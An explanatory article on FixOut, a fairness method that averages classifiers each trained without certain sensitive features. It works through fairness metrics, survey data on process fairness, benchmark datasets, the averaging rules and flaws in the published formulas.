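# Ensembles of feature-ablated classifiers as a fairness intervention

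## What makes a classifier unfair, and how is that measured?

An ensemble of feature-ablated classifiers is a technique for making automated decisions depend less on inputs such as sex or race. A feature-ablated classifier is a model trained and run without one or more chosen inputs. The developer builds several, each missing a different sensitive input, and averages the probabilities they give. The hope is to avoid the loss of accuracy that deleting all the sensitive inputs can cause.

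The technique comes from a computer science group at the Université de Lorraine in France. Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020) described the first version in *LimeOut*, and the group developed it until 2022 under the name FixOut. It belongs to algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how decision software treats different groups of people and what to do when the treatment is unequal. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) report more than twenty measures of fairness from computer science alone and hold that none suits every case.

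### From a probability to a decision

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones into classes. A bank, for example, might have a record for each past borrower that lists features (income, years in the current job, size of the loan) and the outcome, repaid or defaulted. Training fits a model to those records. The model then estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay, and the bank approves applicants whose probability is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves an applicant at 0.63 and refuses another at 0.41. If it raises the threshold to 0.7, it refuses both, although the model has not changed.

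A method that averages probabilities may give every applicant a different probability from the original, but it changes a decision only when the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Sensitive features are any columns in the bank's data that it thinks should not drive the decision. They usually include sex, race and marital status, but the user chooses the list. A proxy is a feature outside that list that carries information about a feature on it. Le Quy and colleagues repeat the standard American example of the zip code, which can stand in for race. A disparity is a difference between groups in the outcomes they get or in the errors the model makes about them.

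### Four measures of outcome

Suppose the bank tests its model on 200 past applicants whose later conduct it knows, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Group B is the "unprivileged group", the literature's term for the group at risk of unfair treatment. A "positive" prediction is the favourable one, here approval.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves (true positives, TP) | 48 | 28 |
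| Repaid, model refuses (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 12 |
| Defaulted, model approves (false positives, FP) | 12 | 6 |
| Defaulted, model refuses (true negatives, TN) | 28 | 54 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The demographic parity gap compares the shares of each group that get approval, whatever they went on to do:

$$\frac{TP_B+FP_B}{100}-\frac{TP_A+FP_A}{100}=0.34-0.60=-0.26$$

The disparate impact ratio uses the same two shares but divides them, so that 1 rather than 0 marks equality:

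$$\frac{0.34}{0.60}=0.57$$

The equal opportunity gap looks only at people who repaid. It is the difference in the true positive rate, the share of good borrowers whom the model approves:

$$\frac{TP_B}{TP_B+FN_B}-\frac{TP_A}{TP_A+FN_A}=\frac{28}{40}-\frac{48}{60}=-0.10$$

The predictive equality gap looks only at people who defaulted. It is the difference in the false positive rate, the share of bad borrowers whom the model approves anyway:

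$$\frac{FP_B}{FP_B+TN_B}-\frac{FP_A}{FP_A+TN_A}=\frac{6}{60}-\frac{12}{40}=-0.20$$

With the subtraction in this order, a negative number means that group B gets the favourable prediction less often. Some writers, including Le Quy and colleagues, subtract the other way for demographic parity, so readers need to check which order a published gap uses. They also need to check what "positive" means. A false positive in a loan model benefits the applicant, but in a model that predicts reoffending it wrongly flags a defendant, so the group with the higher false positive rate is worse off.

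*Making ML models fairer through explanations* (Alves, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020), one of the method's own papers, has an error in its formula for predictive equality. It describes the metric as a difference in false positive rates but gives the denominator as FP + TP. That fraction is the share of approvals that turn out badly, and on the table above it would give a gap of about −0.02 instead of −0.20. *Hybrid processing for algorithmic fairness* (Alves, 2022), the doctoral thesis that gathers the group's work, has the correct denominator, FP + TN.

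The measures disagree because they compare different sets of people. Demographic parity does not depend on who repaid, which Le Quy and colleagues consider its main weakness. A lender could satisfy it by approving the right number of group B applicants at random. The two error-rate measures do depend on who repaid, but using them assumes that the record of past repayment is fair, which it may not be.

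A model usually cannot satisfy all of these criteria at once. In the table, 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B repaid. Suppose a model has the same true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f* in both groups, so that the equal opportunity and predictive equality gaps are both zero. It then approves a share 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of group A and 0.4*t* + 0.6*f* of group B. These shares differ by 0.2(*t* − *f*), which is zero only when *t* equals *f*, and such a model is useless because it approves defaulters as readily as good borrowers. Alves gives the general result that when groups differ in their actual outcomes, a useful model cannot have both equal approval rates and equal error rates. A method that narrows one gap may therefore widen another, so saying that it "improves fairness" means little without specifying which gap narrowed.

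### Judging the inputs instead

All four measures look at what comes out of the model. Process fairness looks at what goes in. In 2016 Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, argued that people have a moral sense of which facts about a person a decision may use, and that measures of outcome miss it. They proposed to measure that sense by asking. For a model that uses a set of features *F*, process fairness is the fraction of people who think it fair to use every feature in the set:

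$$\frac{\left|\bigcap_{f\in F}U_f\right|}{|U|}$$

Here *U* is the set of people surveyed and *U_f* is the set of those who accept feature *f*. A person approves of a model only if they accept every feature it uses, so adding a feature can lower the score but never raise it. A model with no features scores 1, the maximum.

Their test case was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They showed 100 American crowd workers nine features from a public dataset about COMPAS defendants in Broward County, Florida. For each feature, they asked whether it was fair to use it, whether it was fair if it made the prediction more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made black people more likely than white people to get a high risk rating. These are the percentages who answered "fair" for five of the nine features.

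| Feature | No further information | If more accurate | If it raises disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 95 | 93 | 83 |
| Juvenile felonies | 74 | 80 | 61 |
| Age | 44 | 61 | 32 |
| Gender | 26 | 55 | 24 |
| Race | 21 | 42 | 17 |

People's opinion of an input depends partly on its effect. Twice as many people would accept the use of race if it improved accuracy, though they would still be a minority. The researchers then trained a classifier on each of the 512 subsets of the nine features. The most accurate was right 68.1 per cent of the time, but only 12 per cent of respondents accepted all its inputs. Excluding the model with no inputs, the classifier with the highest process fairness (0.95) used only prior offences and was right 63.0 per cent of the time. No classifier with a process fairness above 0.90 was right more than 64.5 per cent of the time.

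One hundred crowd workers do not represent the public, and later surveys by the same group show how much answers vary. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) collected 200 judgements per feature and added a second dataset, on police stops in New York. Very conservative respondents rated the inputs fairer than very liberal respondents did, and were less troubled when an input raised disparity. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about why they object to features. A majority thought half of the ten COMPAS inputs in the survey unfair, mostly for reasons that had little to do with discrimination. In a pilot, respondents cited relevance to the decision in 74 per cent of their answers; other answers questioned whether the feature could be measured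 reliably, or whether the defendant had chosen it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such surveys, reports that respondents objected more to race and political affiliation than to age and health status.

The Lorraine group kept the idea but dropped the survey. Bhargava and colleagues define process fairness as a model not using sensitive features to make predictions, and in practice they measure how heavily it relies on them. The user decides which features are sensitive, which makes the standard far easier to apply, but one person now makes the moral judgement, and it can be idiosyncratic. In the German credit data, for instance, the group treats having given a telephone number as sensitive. Alves's reason is that a company might use the number for marketing, and that having a telephone should not alter anyone's credit risk. That view is defensible,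 but the objection is much less serious than the one to using race.

### Passing one standard and failing the other

Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least five years in the same job and considers nothing else. The model doesn't use sex, and few people would call its one input improper. But if 70 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women meet this requirement, the demographic parity gap is −0.30. The lender can close the gap by lowering the requirement for women until 70 of them qualify, but the model would then use sex to make decisions.

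The COMPAS experiment produced a real case of the second kind. The most accurate classifier used race and gender, among other features. Its gaps between white and non-white defendants in false positive and false negative rates added up to only 0.23 out of a possible 2, so it did well on outcomes. But 88 per cent of respondents rejected at least one of its inputs.

In both datasets that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied in 2018, high process fairness always came with small gaps in error rates. They attributed this to the features that people accepted, which happened to carry little information about race. They warn that a classifier with high process fairness can still have large gaps in error rates when accepted features correlate with sensitive ones. The lender who counts years of employment is an example. Both datasets come from American criminal justice, so they are weak evidence that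 the pattern holds elsewhere.

### Deleting the sensitive features

The obvious way to meet the process standard is to delete every sensitive feature before training, a policy called fairness through unawareness. This produces the fully ablated model, whereas the original model uses all the features. Two complaints about this approach prompted the ensemble method.

The first is lost accuracy, because a model with fewer inputs can make worse predictions. On the COMPAS data, for example, accuracy fell from 68.1 to 64.5 per cent.

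The second is that proxies remain in the data, so a model trained without race can still learn a good deal about it from zip code. Removing every feature correlated with race as well is seldom a good option because, as Le Quy and colleagues point out, the remaining data may be of little use for the prediction.

### Ensembles, LIME and SHAP

An ensemble is a set of classifiers and a rule for combining their outputs into one. The rule here is mostly a plain average. If three members give a loan applicant probabilities of 0.62, 0.44 and 0.56, the ensemble gives 0.54, and at a threshold of 0.5 the bank approves the loan even though one member's probability is below the threshold. Ensembles often predict better than their members do, partly because the members make different mistakes. Several standard classifiers are already ensembles. A random forest, for example, combines many decision trees,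 so an average of feature-ablated random forests is an ensemble of ensembles.

The Lorraine group measures how much a model relies on a feature using explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. For a single prediction about one person, both methods list features with a number for each one's contribution. The number's sign shows which way the feature pushed the prediction, and its size shows how strongly. Alves shows a LIME explanation from a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Having no capital gains contributes 0.29 towards "no", and being a husband contributes 0.15 towards "yes".

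LIME gets these numbers by making many slightly altered copies of the person's record and running the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and the formula's coefficients are the contributions. SHAP also fits a linear formula, but weights the altered copies so that the coefficients are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP's contributions, added to a base value, equal the model's output for that person. Neither method requires access to the model's internals. Both explain single predictions, so describing the whole model requires adding up contributions over many people.

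### The datasets

Five public datasets recur in the experiments. The sizes and sensitive features below are those that Alves and colleagues used in 2020.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | What the model predicts | Sensitive features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 14 | Income above $50,000 a year | Marital status, race, sex |
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | Status and sex (one column), telephone, foreign worker |
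| LSAC | 26,551 | 11 | Law student passes the bar exam | Race, sex |
| HMDA | 92,793 | 28 | Mortgage is high-priced | Sex, race, ethnicity |
| Taiwanese credit default | 30,000 | 23 | Card holder defaults on payment | Sex, marriage |

Adult is an extract from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, and the full version has 48,842 rows. LSAC is named after the Law School Admission Council, which followed students from 1991 to 1997. Alves's thesis adds family income to the LSAC dataset's sensitive features. HMDA contains records that lenders publish under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The Taiwanese data date from 2005 and, according to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021), followed a wave of card defaults. Alves and colleagues count three sensitive features for the Taiwanese data in their table but name only two.

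Most of these datasets have many more examples of one class than the other, which affects how to interpret accuracy. Based on the class ratios that Le Quy and colleagues give, a model that always predicted the more common class would be right about 75 per cent of the time on Adult, 70 per cent on German credit, 78 per cent on the Taiwanese data and 89 per cent on their somewhat smaller version of the law school data.

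Fairness researchers commonly test their methods on the Adult and German credit datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed 558 articles on fairness and found Adult in 118 of them and German credit in 35. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) still lists these two as the most used. Fabris and colleagues doubt that either should be a standard test dataset, citing contrived prediction tasks, noisy data, coding mistakes and age (the German records date from 1973–1975).

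One of the coding mistakes matters for the ensemble method. German credit has no separate column for sex, only one that combines it with marital status, and Fabris and colleagues cite documentation showing that nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from it. Researchers have split the column anyway. Le Quy and colleagues, for example, report that 35.2 per cent of the women and 27.7 per cent of the men were bad risks. Because the labels don't reliably identify sex, a gap between "men" and "women" in the German data, before or after any intervention, is not good evidence about either sex. The problem affects contributions less than disparities, since we can still measure how heavily a model relies on the combined column.

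## How is an ensemble of feature-ablated classifiers built?

The procedure has two stages. The first measures how heavily the original model relies on each feature and checks whether any sensitive feature ranks near the top. If any does, the second stage builds the ensemble; otherwise, the user keeps the original model.

Bhargava and colleagues named LimeOut (June 2020) after LIME and "dropout", a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. LimeOut instead permanently removes features that the user has named. Six months later, *FixOut* (Alves, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020) let the user replace LIME with SHAP or any other method that scores features, and added a weighted average. FixOut's user supplies a trained model, its data, a list of sensitive features, an explanation method and a number *k*, which sets how many of the top-ranked features to check.

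### Ranking the features

To describe the whole model, the software explains a sample of predictions with LIME or SHAP and adds up each feature's contributions. It can draw the sample at random or by "submodular pick", a procedure introduced with LIME that looks for a small set of people whose explanations cover as many important features as possible without repeating one another. The software then ranks the features by the absolute value of their totals.

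Alves gives this ranking for a bagging classifier trained on the Adult data. The classifier combines decision trees trained on random resamples of the data, and the explanations come from LIME.

| Rank | Feature | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital gain | 8.13 |
| 2 | Years of education | 3.18 |
| 3 | Age | 1.82 |
| 4 | **Marital status** | 1.35 |
| 5 | Hours worked per week | 0.77 |
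| 6 | Education | −0.52 |
| 7 | Country | −0.35 |
| 8 | **Race** | 0.20 |
| 9 | **Sex** | 0.18 |
| 10 | Occupation | 0.06 |

Because these numbers are sums, their magnitude grows with the number of explanations sampled. In Alves's tests on the German credit data, the average SHAP total for the combined sex and marital status column was −3.1 with 50 randomly chosen explanations and −6.8 with 100. Totals from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same number of explanations.

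Summing also lets opposite contributions cancel. Suppose a sample has 25 men and 25 women, and sex contributes +0.1 to the prediction for each man and −0.1 for each woman. The total is zero, so sex falls to the bottom of the ranking even though it affected all 50 predictions. Summing absolute values would avoid this.

Small samples also make the ranking unstable. Alves trained and checked models on the German data 50 times. With LIME, at least one sensitive feature reached the top ten in 38 of the 50 runs using five randomly chosen explanations, and in all 50 using 100 explanations. With SHAP, at least one did so in every run at every sample size.

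### The check on the top *k*

The software classes a model as unfair if sensitive features are among its *k* highest-ranked features. Bhargava and colleagues set *k* to 10, though the user can change it. The Adult model above has three sensitive features in its top ten, so it counts as unfair.

A cut-off of ten is generous for datasets with so few features. The law school data have 11 features, three of them sensitive, so a top ten must include at least two sensitive features, however little the model uses them. Alves's models of these data failed the check in all 50 runs, regardless of explanation method and sample size. Adult has 14 features, and a random ranking would put at least one of its three sensitive features in the top ten 99 per cent of the time. For German credit, with 20 features, this would happen 89 per cent of the time. Failing the check is therefore weak evidence that a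 model relies on sensitive features, and the size of their contributions is more informative.

The group has changed how many sensitive features must be found to trigger the second stage. LimeOut required at least two. When it found only one in a random forest trained on the German data, it did not change the model, even though Bhargava and colleagues noticed that dropping that feature made the model more accurate. The first FixOut paper kept the requirement of two. *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data* (Alves, Amblard and colleagues, 2021) lowered it to one, and Alves's thesis also uses one.

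### Training the members

Let *i* be the number of sensitive features in the top *k*. The software trains *i* models that each lack one of these features, plus one model that lacks all of them. These models form the ensemble, which excludes the original model. They all use the same learning algorithm as the original. FixOut's *Tutorial 1* (2021) lists eight supported types, including logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Each model must output a probability rather than only a yes or no, because the ensemble averages these probabilities.

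With *i* sensitive features, there are 2^*i* − 1 ways to remove at least one, which is 7 ways for three features and 1,023 for ten. Bhargava and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by training only the "one or all" models, so they need 4 models for three features and 11 for ten. They suggest trying other subsets in future work. For three features, training all the combinations would take only three more models and would omit each feature slightly more often, from four of the seven models instead of two of the four.

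The versions differ in which sensitive features the last member lacks. In the 2021 algorithm and the thesis, it lacks only those that reached the top *k*, so when *k* is 10, a sensitive feature ranked eleventh stays in every member. In the first FixOut paper, the last member lacks every feature on the user's list. The tutorial's code also passes the whole list to the ensemble, even though only one of the three sensitive features is in its German credit model's top ten. Using the whole list is safer, because a model that loses one sensitive feature may rely more on another that the original model hardly used. The user must also name any proxies to remove with each sensitive feature, since this version of the software doesn't detect them.

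If only one sensitive feature reaches the top *k*, the model that lacks one feature and the model that lacks all of them are the same, so the "ensemble" is a single feature-ablated classifier. This is fairness through unawareness, the policy that the method was meant to improve on. Lowering the trigger from two features to one therefore made the method delete the feature, without any averaging, in cases where LimeOut had done nothing.

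The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of sensitive features. With three features, training takes four rounds, and every prediction requires running four models instead of one. This takes little computation for a logistic regression on a few thousand rows, but Alves warns that it can take a great deal for large models. Explanations also take time. Alves did not test a 10 per cent sample of Adult because producing more than 3,000 explanations would have taken too long.

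### One applicant and four members

Suppose a lender screens applicants with a model trained on the Adult data, accepting anyone whose predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 a year is at least 0.5. One applicant is an unmarried woman. The probabilities below are invented.

| Model | Probability | Decision if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.46 | Refuse |
| Without marital status | 0.58 | Accept |
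| Without sex | 0.49 | Refuse |
| Without race | 0.47 | Refuse |
| Without all three | 0.62 | Accept |

The ensemble averages the last four:

$$\frac{0.58+0.49+0.47+0.62}{4}=0.54$$

The lender now accepts an applicant whom the original model would have rejected. In this example, marital status accounted for most of the reduction in the applicant's probability, and two of the four members still use it, so the ensemble's probability is well below the 0.62 from the fully ablated model. An average always lies between its lowest and highest members, so any choice of positive weights would have given this applicant a probability between 0.47 and 0.62.

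### Three averaging rules

LimeOut has only the simple average, in which every member counts equally. If $P_t(x)$ is the probability that member *t* gives to person *x*, the ensemble's probability is

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{t=1}^{i+1}P_t(x)$$

FixOut's weighted average is meant to give more weight to members that lack the features on which the original model relied most. It first rescales the contributions so that the lowest in the top *k* becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $c_t$ is the contribution of the sensitive feature that member *t* lacks, its rescaled value is

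$$c'_t=\frac{c_t-\min}{\max-\min}$$

The fully ablated member has no single feature of its own, so the rule gives it the value 1. Each member's weight is its value divided by the sum of all the values:

$$w_t=\frac{c'_t}{1+\sum_{u=1}^{i}c'_u}\quad (t\le i),\qquad w_{i+1}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{u=1}^{i}c'_u}$$

$$P(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{i+1}w_tP_t(x)$$

In the Adult ranking above, the lowest contribution is −0.52 (education) and the highest is 8.13 (capital gain). The rescaled values are 0.216 for marital status, 0.084 for race and 0.081 for sex. Dividing by 1.381, the sum with the extra 1, gives these weights:

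| Member | Weight | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without marital status | 0.157 | 0.58 | 0.091 |
| Without sex | 0.058 | 0.49 | 0.029 |
| Without race | 0.060 | 0.47 | 0.028 |
| Without all three | 0.724 | 0.62 | 0.449 |
| Ensemble | | | 0.60 |

Almost three quarters of the weight goes to the fully ablated model. No rescaled contribution can exceed 1, so that model always gets at least as much weight as any other member. If an ordinary feature such as capital gain dominates the ranking, the sensitive features get small values and the ensemble behaves much like the fully ablated model alone. It then has little protection against the loss of accuracy that averaging was meant to prevent.

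The thesis adds a learned average. For each person in the data, it takes the members' probabilities as inputs and the actual outcome as the target, and fits a logistic regression:

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\beta_0+\sum_t\beta_tP_t(x)\right)}}$$

The coefficients $\beta_t$ serve as the weights. Suppose they are 1.2 for the member without marital status, 0.4 for the one without sex, 0.3 for the one without race and 2.1 for the one without any of the three. Dividing by their sum, 4.0, gives weights of 0.30, 0.10, 0.075 and 0.525, and the applicant's probability is then 0.58. Alves doesn't mention dividing by the sum, but some such step is necessary because logistic regression coefficients need not add up to 1. They can also be negative.

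A bigger concern is that the regression behind the learned average picks the combination that best predicts actual outcomes, with no penalty for using a sensitive feature. If marital status predicts income well, the regression may favour the members that kept it. Alves's experiments on tabular data (data in rows and columns) compare only the simple and weighted averages, so they don't show how the learned average behaves.

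### A fault in the weighted average

The formula for the weighted average fails when a sensitive feature has a large negative contribution. Alves gives an example without pointing out the problem. These are the SHAP totals for a random forest on the German credit data:

| Feature | Total contribution |
|---|---|
| **Sex and marital status** | −10.76 |
| Property | 10.68 |
| Credit history | 10.26 |
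| Years at current residence | 8.11 |
| Years in current job | 6.82 |
| Current account | 6.31 |
| Housing | −5.65 |
| Instalment rate | 5.13 |
| Duration of loan | 4.84 |
| **Telephone** | 3.98 |

The formula gives a weight of 0 to the member without the combined sex and marital status column, because that column's contribution is the lowest in the list. This member should get a large weight, since the model relies on that column more than on any other. Telephone's contribution becomes (3.98 + 10.76) / (10.68 + 10.76) = 0.69. The weights are 0 for the member without the sex column, 0.69/1.69 = 0.41 for the member without telephone, and 1/1.69 = 0.59 for the member without either.

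The member trained without the telephone feature still uses the sex column. The weighted average gives this member more than the 0.33 weight it would have in a simple average, which increases the influence of sex, the feature the ensemble should suppress.

The sign of a total means little in this setting. In another of Alves's tests on the German data, the same column was the most important feature under both sampling methods, but its average SHAP total was −6.84 with random sampling and +6.85 with submodular pick. Under the printed formula, changing the sampling method could move the member that lacks that column from the smallest weight to one of the largest.

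Taking absolute values first would solve this problem but leave a smaller one:

| Member | Simple average | Weighted, signed | Weighted, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sex and marital status | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Without telephone | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Without both | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Telephone is now the lowest of the ten, so the member that lacks only telephone gets no weight. The same would happen to any sensitive feature in last place. A better formula would divide each absolute contribution by the largest one without subtracting anything. The weights would then be 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

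Neither the first FixOut paper nor the thesis mentions absolute values in this formula. The public tutorial doesn't show which formula the software used, because FixOut's example builds its ensemble without passing it any contributions. But Alves's results suggest that the experiments used absolute values. An ensemble's SHAP contributions are the weighted average of its members' contributions. With the signed weights, the sex column should therefore contribute about 0.41 × −10.76 = −4.4 to the weighted ensemble, which would rank it seventh in the top ten. With the absolute weights, it should contribute nothing, and telephone should contribute about 0.50 × 3.98 = 2.0. Alves's top ten for that ensemble includes neither sensitive feature, and the tenth feature contributes 2.12, which fits the absolute weights but not the signed ones. This is only one example, and a retrained member may use the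 sex column more or less than the original model did, so anyone who implements the method should choose the formula deliberately.

### Choosing *k* automatically

A small *k* can hide a sensitive feature that matters, and a large one can flag a feature that hardly matters. In 2021 Alves and colleagues proposed a procedure called Find-K to choose the number from the contributions themselves. It uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest and low when the values are spread more evenly:

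$$\gamma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{c_j-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the *n* contributions and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Find-K removes features from the bottom of the ranking one at a time, recalculating the kurtosis after each removal. It stops when the kurtosis differs from its starting value by more than a threshold α, and *k* is the number of features left.

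The ten signed contributions in the German table have a kurtosis of 3.27. Removing telephone lowers it to 2.94, and then removing loan duration lowers it to 2.56. The total change of 0.71 exceeds the α of 0.5, so the procedure stops with *k* at 8. Telephone is no longer in the top *k*, which leaves one sensitive feature and reduces the ensemble to a single model.

Find-K replaces the choice of *k* with the choice of α, and the outcome depends heavily on that choice. Alves tested it on random forests trained on the German data, with LIME and random sampling:

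| α | Average *k* | Runs out of 50 in which the model failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 49 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 43 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2 |

Alves recommends setting α between 0.5 and 1, arguing that one value can suit many combinations of model and dataset, whereas *k* would need adjusting for each. At the lower end of that range, Find-K mostly reproduces the top ten the group was already using.

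### Words as sensitive features

The 2021 paper also extends the method to text and tests it on a classifier that labels tweets as offensive or not. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers trained on these tweets were biased against African-American English, partly because some words that count as slurs in standard American English are familiar terms between friends in African-American English. Each word in the vocabulary is a feature, and the software removes a word by deleting every occurrence of it. Different spellings count as different words.

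The "one or all" design works badly for a long list of words because each word is missing from only two members, the one that lacks that word alone and the one that lacks them all. With eight sensitive words there are nine members, and seven of them still use any given word. The average prediction therefore changes little, even though each added word requires training another classifier.

The solution was to remove words in groups. Alves sorts eight words (six forms of racial slurs, plus "black" and "white") into three groups. Three members of the ensemble each lack one group, and a fourth lacks all eight words. Each word is missing from half of the members, and the ensemble needs four models instead of nine. The same approach should work for tabular data with many sensitive features, although the research group's experiments on such data used at most three.

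The user has to choose both the words and the groups. Alves acknowledges that choosing the words is not straightforward, since the most important words for detecting offensive tweets are insults, and a model that ignored all of them would be useless. Alves leaves automating the choice for future work.

### Avoiding retraining in neural networks

Neural networks are slow to train and slow to explain with LIME or SHAP, so the thesis describes a separate version for them, FixOut-NN, which requires no further training. A neural language classifier first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. FixOut-NN places a filter between the embeddings and the trained network to remove the embeddings of certain sensitive words. Each member of the ensemble is the same network with a different filter.

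Because the filters work on numbers instead of text, the ensemble's output is a smooth function of its input, and the software can use a faster explanation method, PathExplain. This method compares the input *x* with a neutral baseline *x*\* and moves gradually from one to the other, adding up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way:

$$\Phi_j(x)=(x_j-x^*_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x^*+a(x-x^*)\right)}{\partial x_j}\,da$$

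Here *f* is the model, $\Phi_j$ is the contribution of feature *j*, and *a* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

The members of FixOut-NN are not feature-ablated classifiers in the full sense, because the network was trained with the sensitive words included. One advantage is that a network with fixed weights cannot make up for a missing feature by relying more on its proxies, as a retrained model can. But the network was also not trained to classify tweets with those words removed, so its probabilities may be less reliable when a filter removes them.

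### The software since the thesis

Alves defended the thesis in December 2022. In September 2023, the group announced on FixOut's website that the work had become part of a startup project. Sayens, the regional technology-transfer office behind FixOut, has offered the software for use in human resources, insurance and banking.

The current Python package focuses more on inspecting models than on building ensembles. The introductory example in FixOut's *Algorithmic inspection for trustworthy ML models* takes a trained model and a list of sensitive features, calculates fairness metrics and opens a dashboard, but trains no new ensemble members. FixOut's documentation does list mitigation among the package's functions, and describes the software as still in development. The dashboard partly fills a gap in the research version by listing the other features that correlate with each sensitive one,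 and FixOut's developers tell users to treat any highly correlated feature as sensitive too. As of November 2026, the latest release was from April 2025.

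## How far does averaging reduce a model's use of a sensitive feature?

When the software flags two or more sensitive features, averaging weakens the influence of each one but never removes it, because some members of the ensemble still use it. The ensemble would therefore score the same as the original model on Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' survey measure of process fairness, since its members together use all the original inputs. The Lorraine group's case for the method depends on how much less the ensemble relies on each feature. This reduction can be predicted with simple arithmetic and checked against the group's experiments.

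### The arithmetic of dilution

With *i* flagged features, *i* − 1 of the *i* + 1 members still use any given one. In a simple average, the share of the weight that goes to members using a given feature is

$$\frac{i-1}{i+1}=1-\frac{2}{i+1}$$

| Flagged features | Members | Members that use a given feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 11 | 9 | 0.82 |
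| 20 | 21 | 19 | 0.90 |

The share approaches 1 as the list grows, so a user who names many sensitive features gets little reduction in any of them.

If only an applicant's recorded sex changes, the members trained without sex give the same probability as before. With three flagged features, two of the four members are trained with sex. If the probability from each of those two changes by 0.08, the ensemble's probability changes by half that, 0.04.

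This calculation assumes that the members that keep a feature rely on it as heavily as the original model did. They may not, because the software has retrained them on different inputs. If *r* is their average reliance divided by the original model's, the ensemble keeps this fraction of the original reliance:

$$r\times\frac{i-1}{i+1}$$

The same formula applies to SHAP contributions, which average across members as probabilities do. It holds only approximately for LIME, which draws new randomly altered copies of the record each time it runs.

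The share of members that use a given feature depends on which members the software trains. If it trained one for every possible combination of removed features, the share would be below half, however long the list of features. With ten features, it would be 511 out of 1,023. Removing features in groups takes far less computation. With *g* groups, the share is (*g* − 1)/(*g* + 1), so two groups always give a third, however many features they contain.

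Under the weighted average, the share depends on the contributions. Let *C* be the sum of the rescaled contributions of all the flagged features. The weight on members that use feature *s* is

$$\frac{C-c'_s}{1+C}$$

For the Adult ranking used earlier to illustrate the weights, the shares are 0.12 for marital status, 0.22 for race and 0.22 for sex. The simple average would give 0.50 for each. Most of the difference comes from the heavy weight on the fully ablated member.

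The weighted rule never keeps a larger share of the most important sensitive feature than the simple average does, but it can keep a larger share of a minor one. Suppose two flagged features have rescaled contributions of 1 and 0. The member that lacks only the first feature and the fully ablated member each get half the weight. The second feature therefore has a share of 0.50, compared with 0.33 under the simple average.

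### What the contributions did in 50 runs

Alves measured contributions before and after the intervention on the Adult, German credit and law school data. The models were logistic regression, random forests, bagging and AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple models and makes each one concentrate on its predecessors' mistakes. Alves ran each experiment 50 times and averaged the total contributions. These are the results for random forests on Adult, with the percentage of the original contribution that remained:

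| Feature and method | Original | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status, LIME | 8.10 | 4.63 (57%) | 1.05 (13%) |
| Race, LIME | 11.88 | 5.77 (49%) | 1.45 (12%) |
| Sex, LIME | 9.59 | 5.80 (60%) | 1.70 (18%) |
| Marital status, SHAP | −23.29 | −11.68 (50%) | −1.73 (7%) |
| Race, SHAP | 1.29 | 0.86 (67%) | 1.30 (101%) |
| Sex, SHAP | 9.25 | 3.13 (34%) | 0.55 (6%) |

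The LIME results for the simple average are close to the predicted half, which implies that the members that kept a feature relied on it 0.97 to 1.21 times as heavily as the original model did. The SHAP results vary more but average 50 per cent.

The weighted average reduced five of the six contributions much further. The sixth, race under SHAP, started as the smallest of the three SHAP contributions and did not fall at all. With three flagged features, the weighted rule puts at most two thirds of the weight on members that use a given one. If SHAP measured the contributions correctly, the members that kept race must therefore have relied on it at least 1.5 times as heavily as the original model did.

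The comparison covers 72 average contributions across all three datasets, four algorithms, three sensitive features and two explanation methods. The simple average brought 59 of them closer to zero and moved 7 further away, while 6 stayed the same to two decimal places. Many were already tiny. Among the 43 that started at 1 or more in absolute value, the median contribution fell to 37 per cent of the original under the simple average and 13 per cent under the weighted one.

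A median of 37 per cent fits the arithmetic, since some of these ensembles had two flagged features and others had three. Alves notes that a few sensitive features seldom reached the top ten, such as foreign worker status in three of the four German models and race in the Adult bagging models. For one German random forest with two flagged features, the predicted figure is 33 per cent. SHAP's total for the combined sex and marital status column fell from −10.76 to −3.31, or 31 per cent of its original size. The total for telephone fell less, from 3.98 to 2.27, or 57 per cent of its original size.

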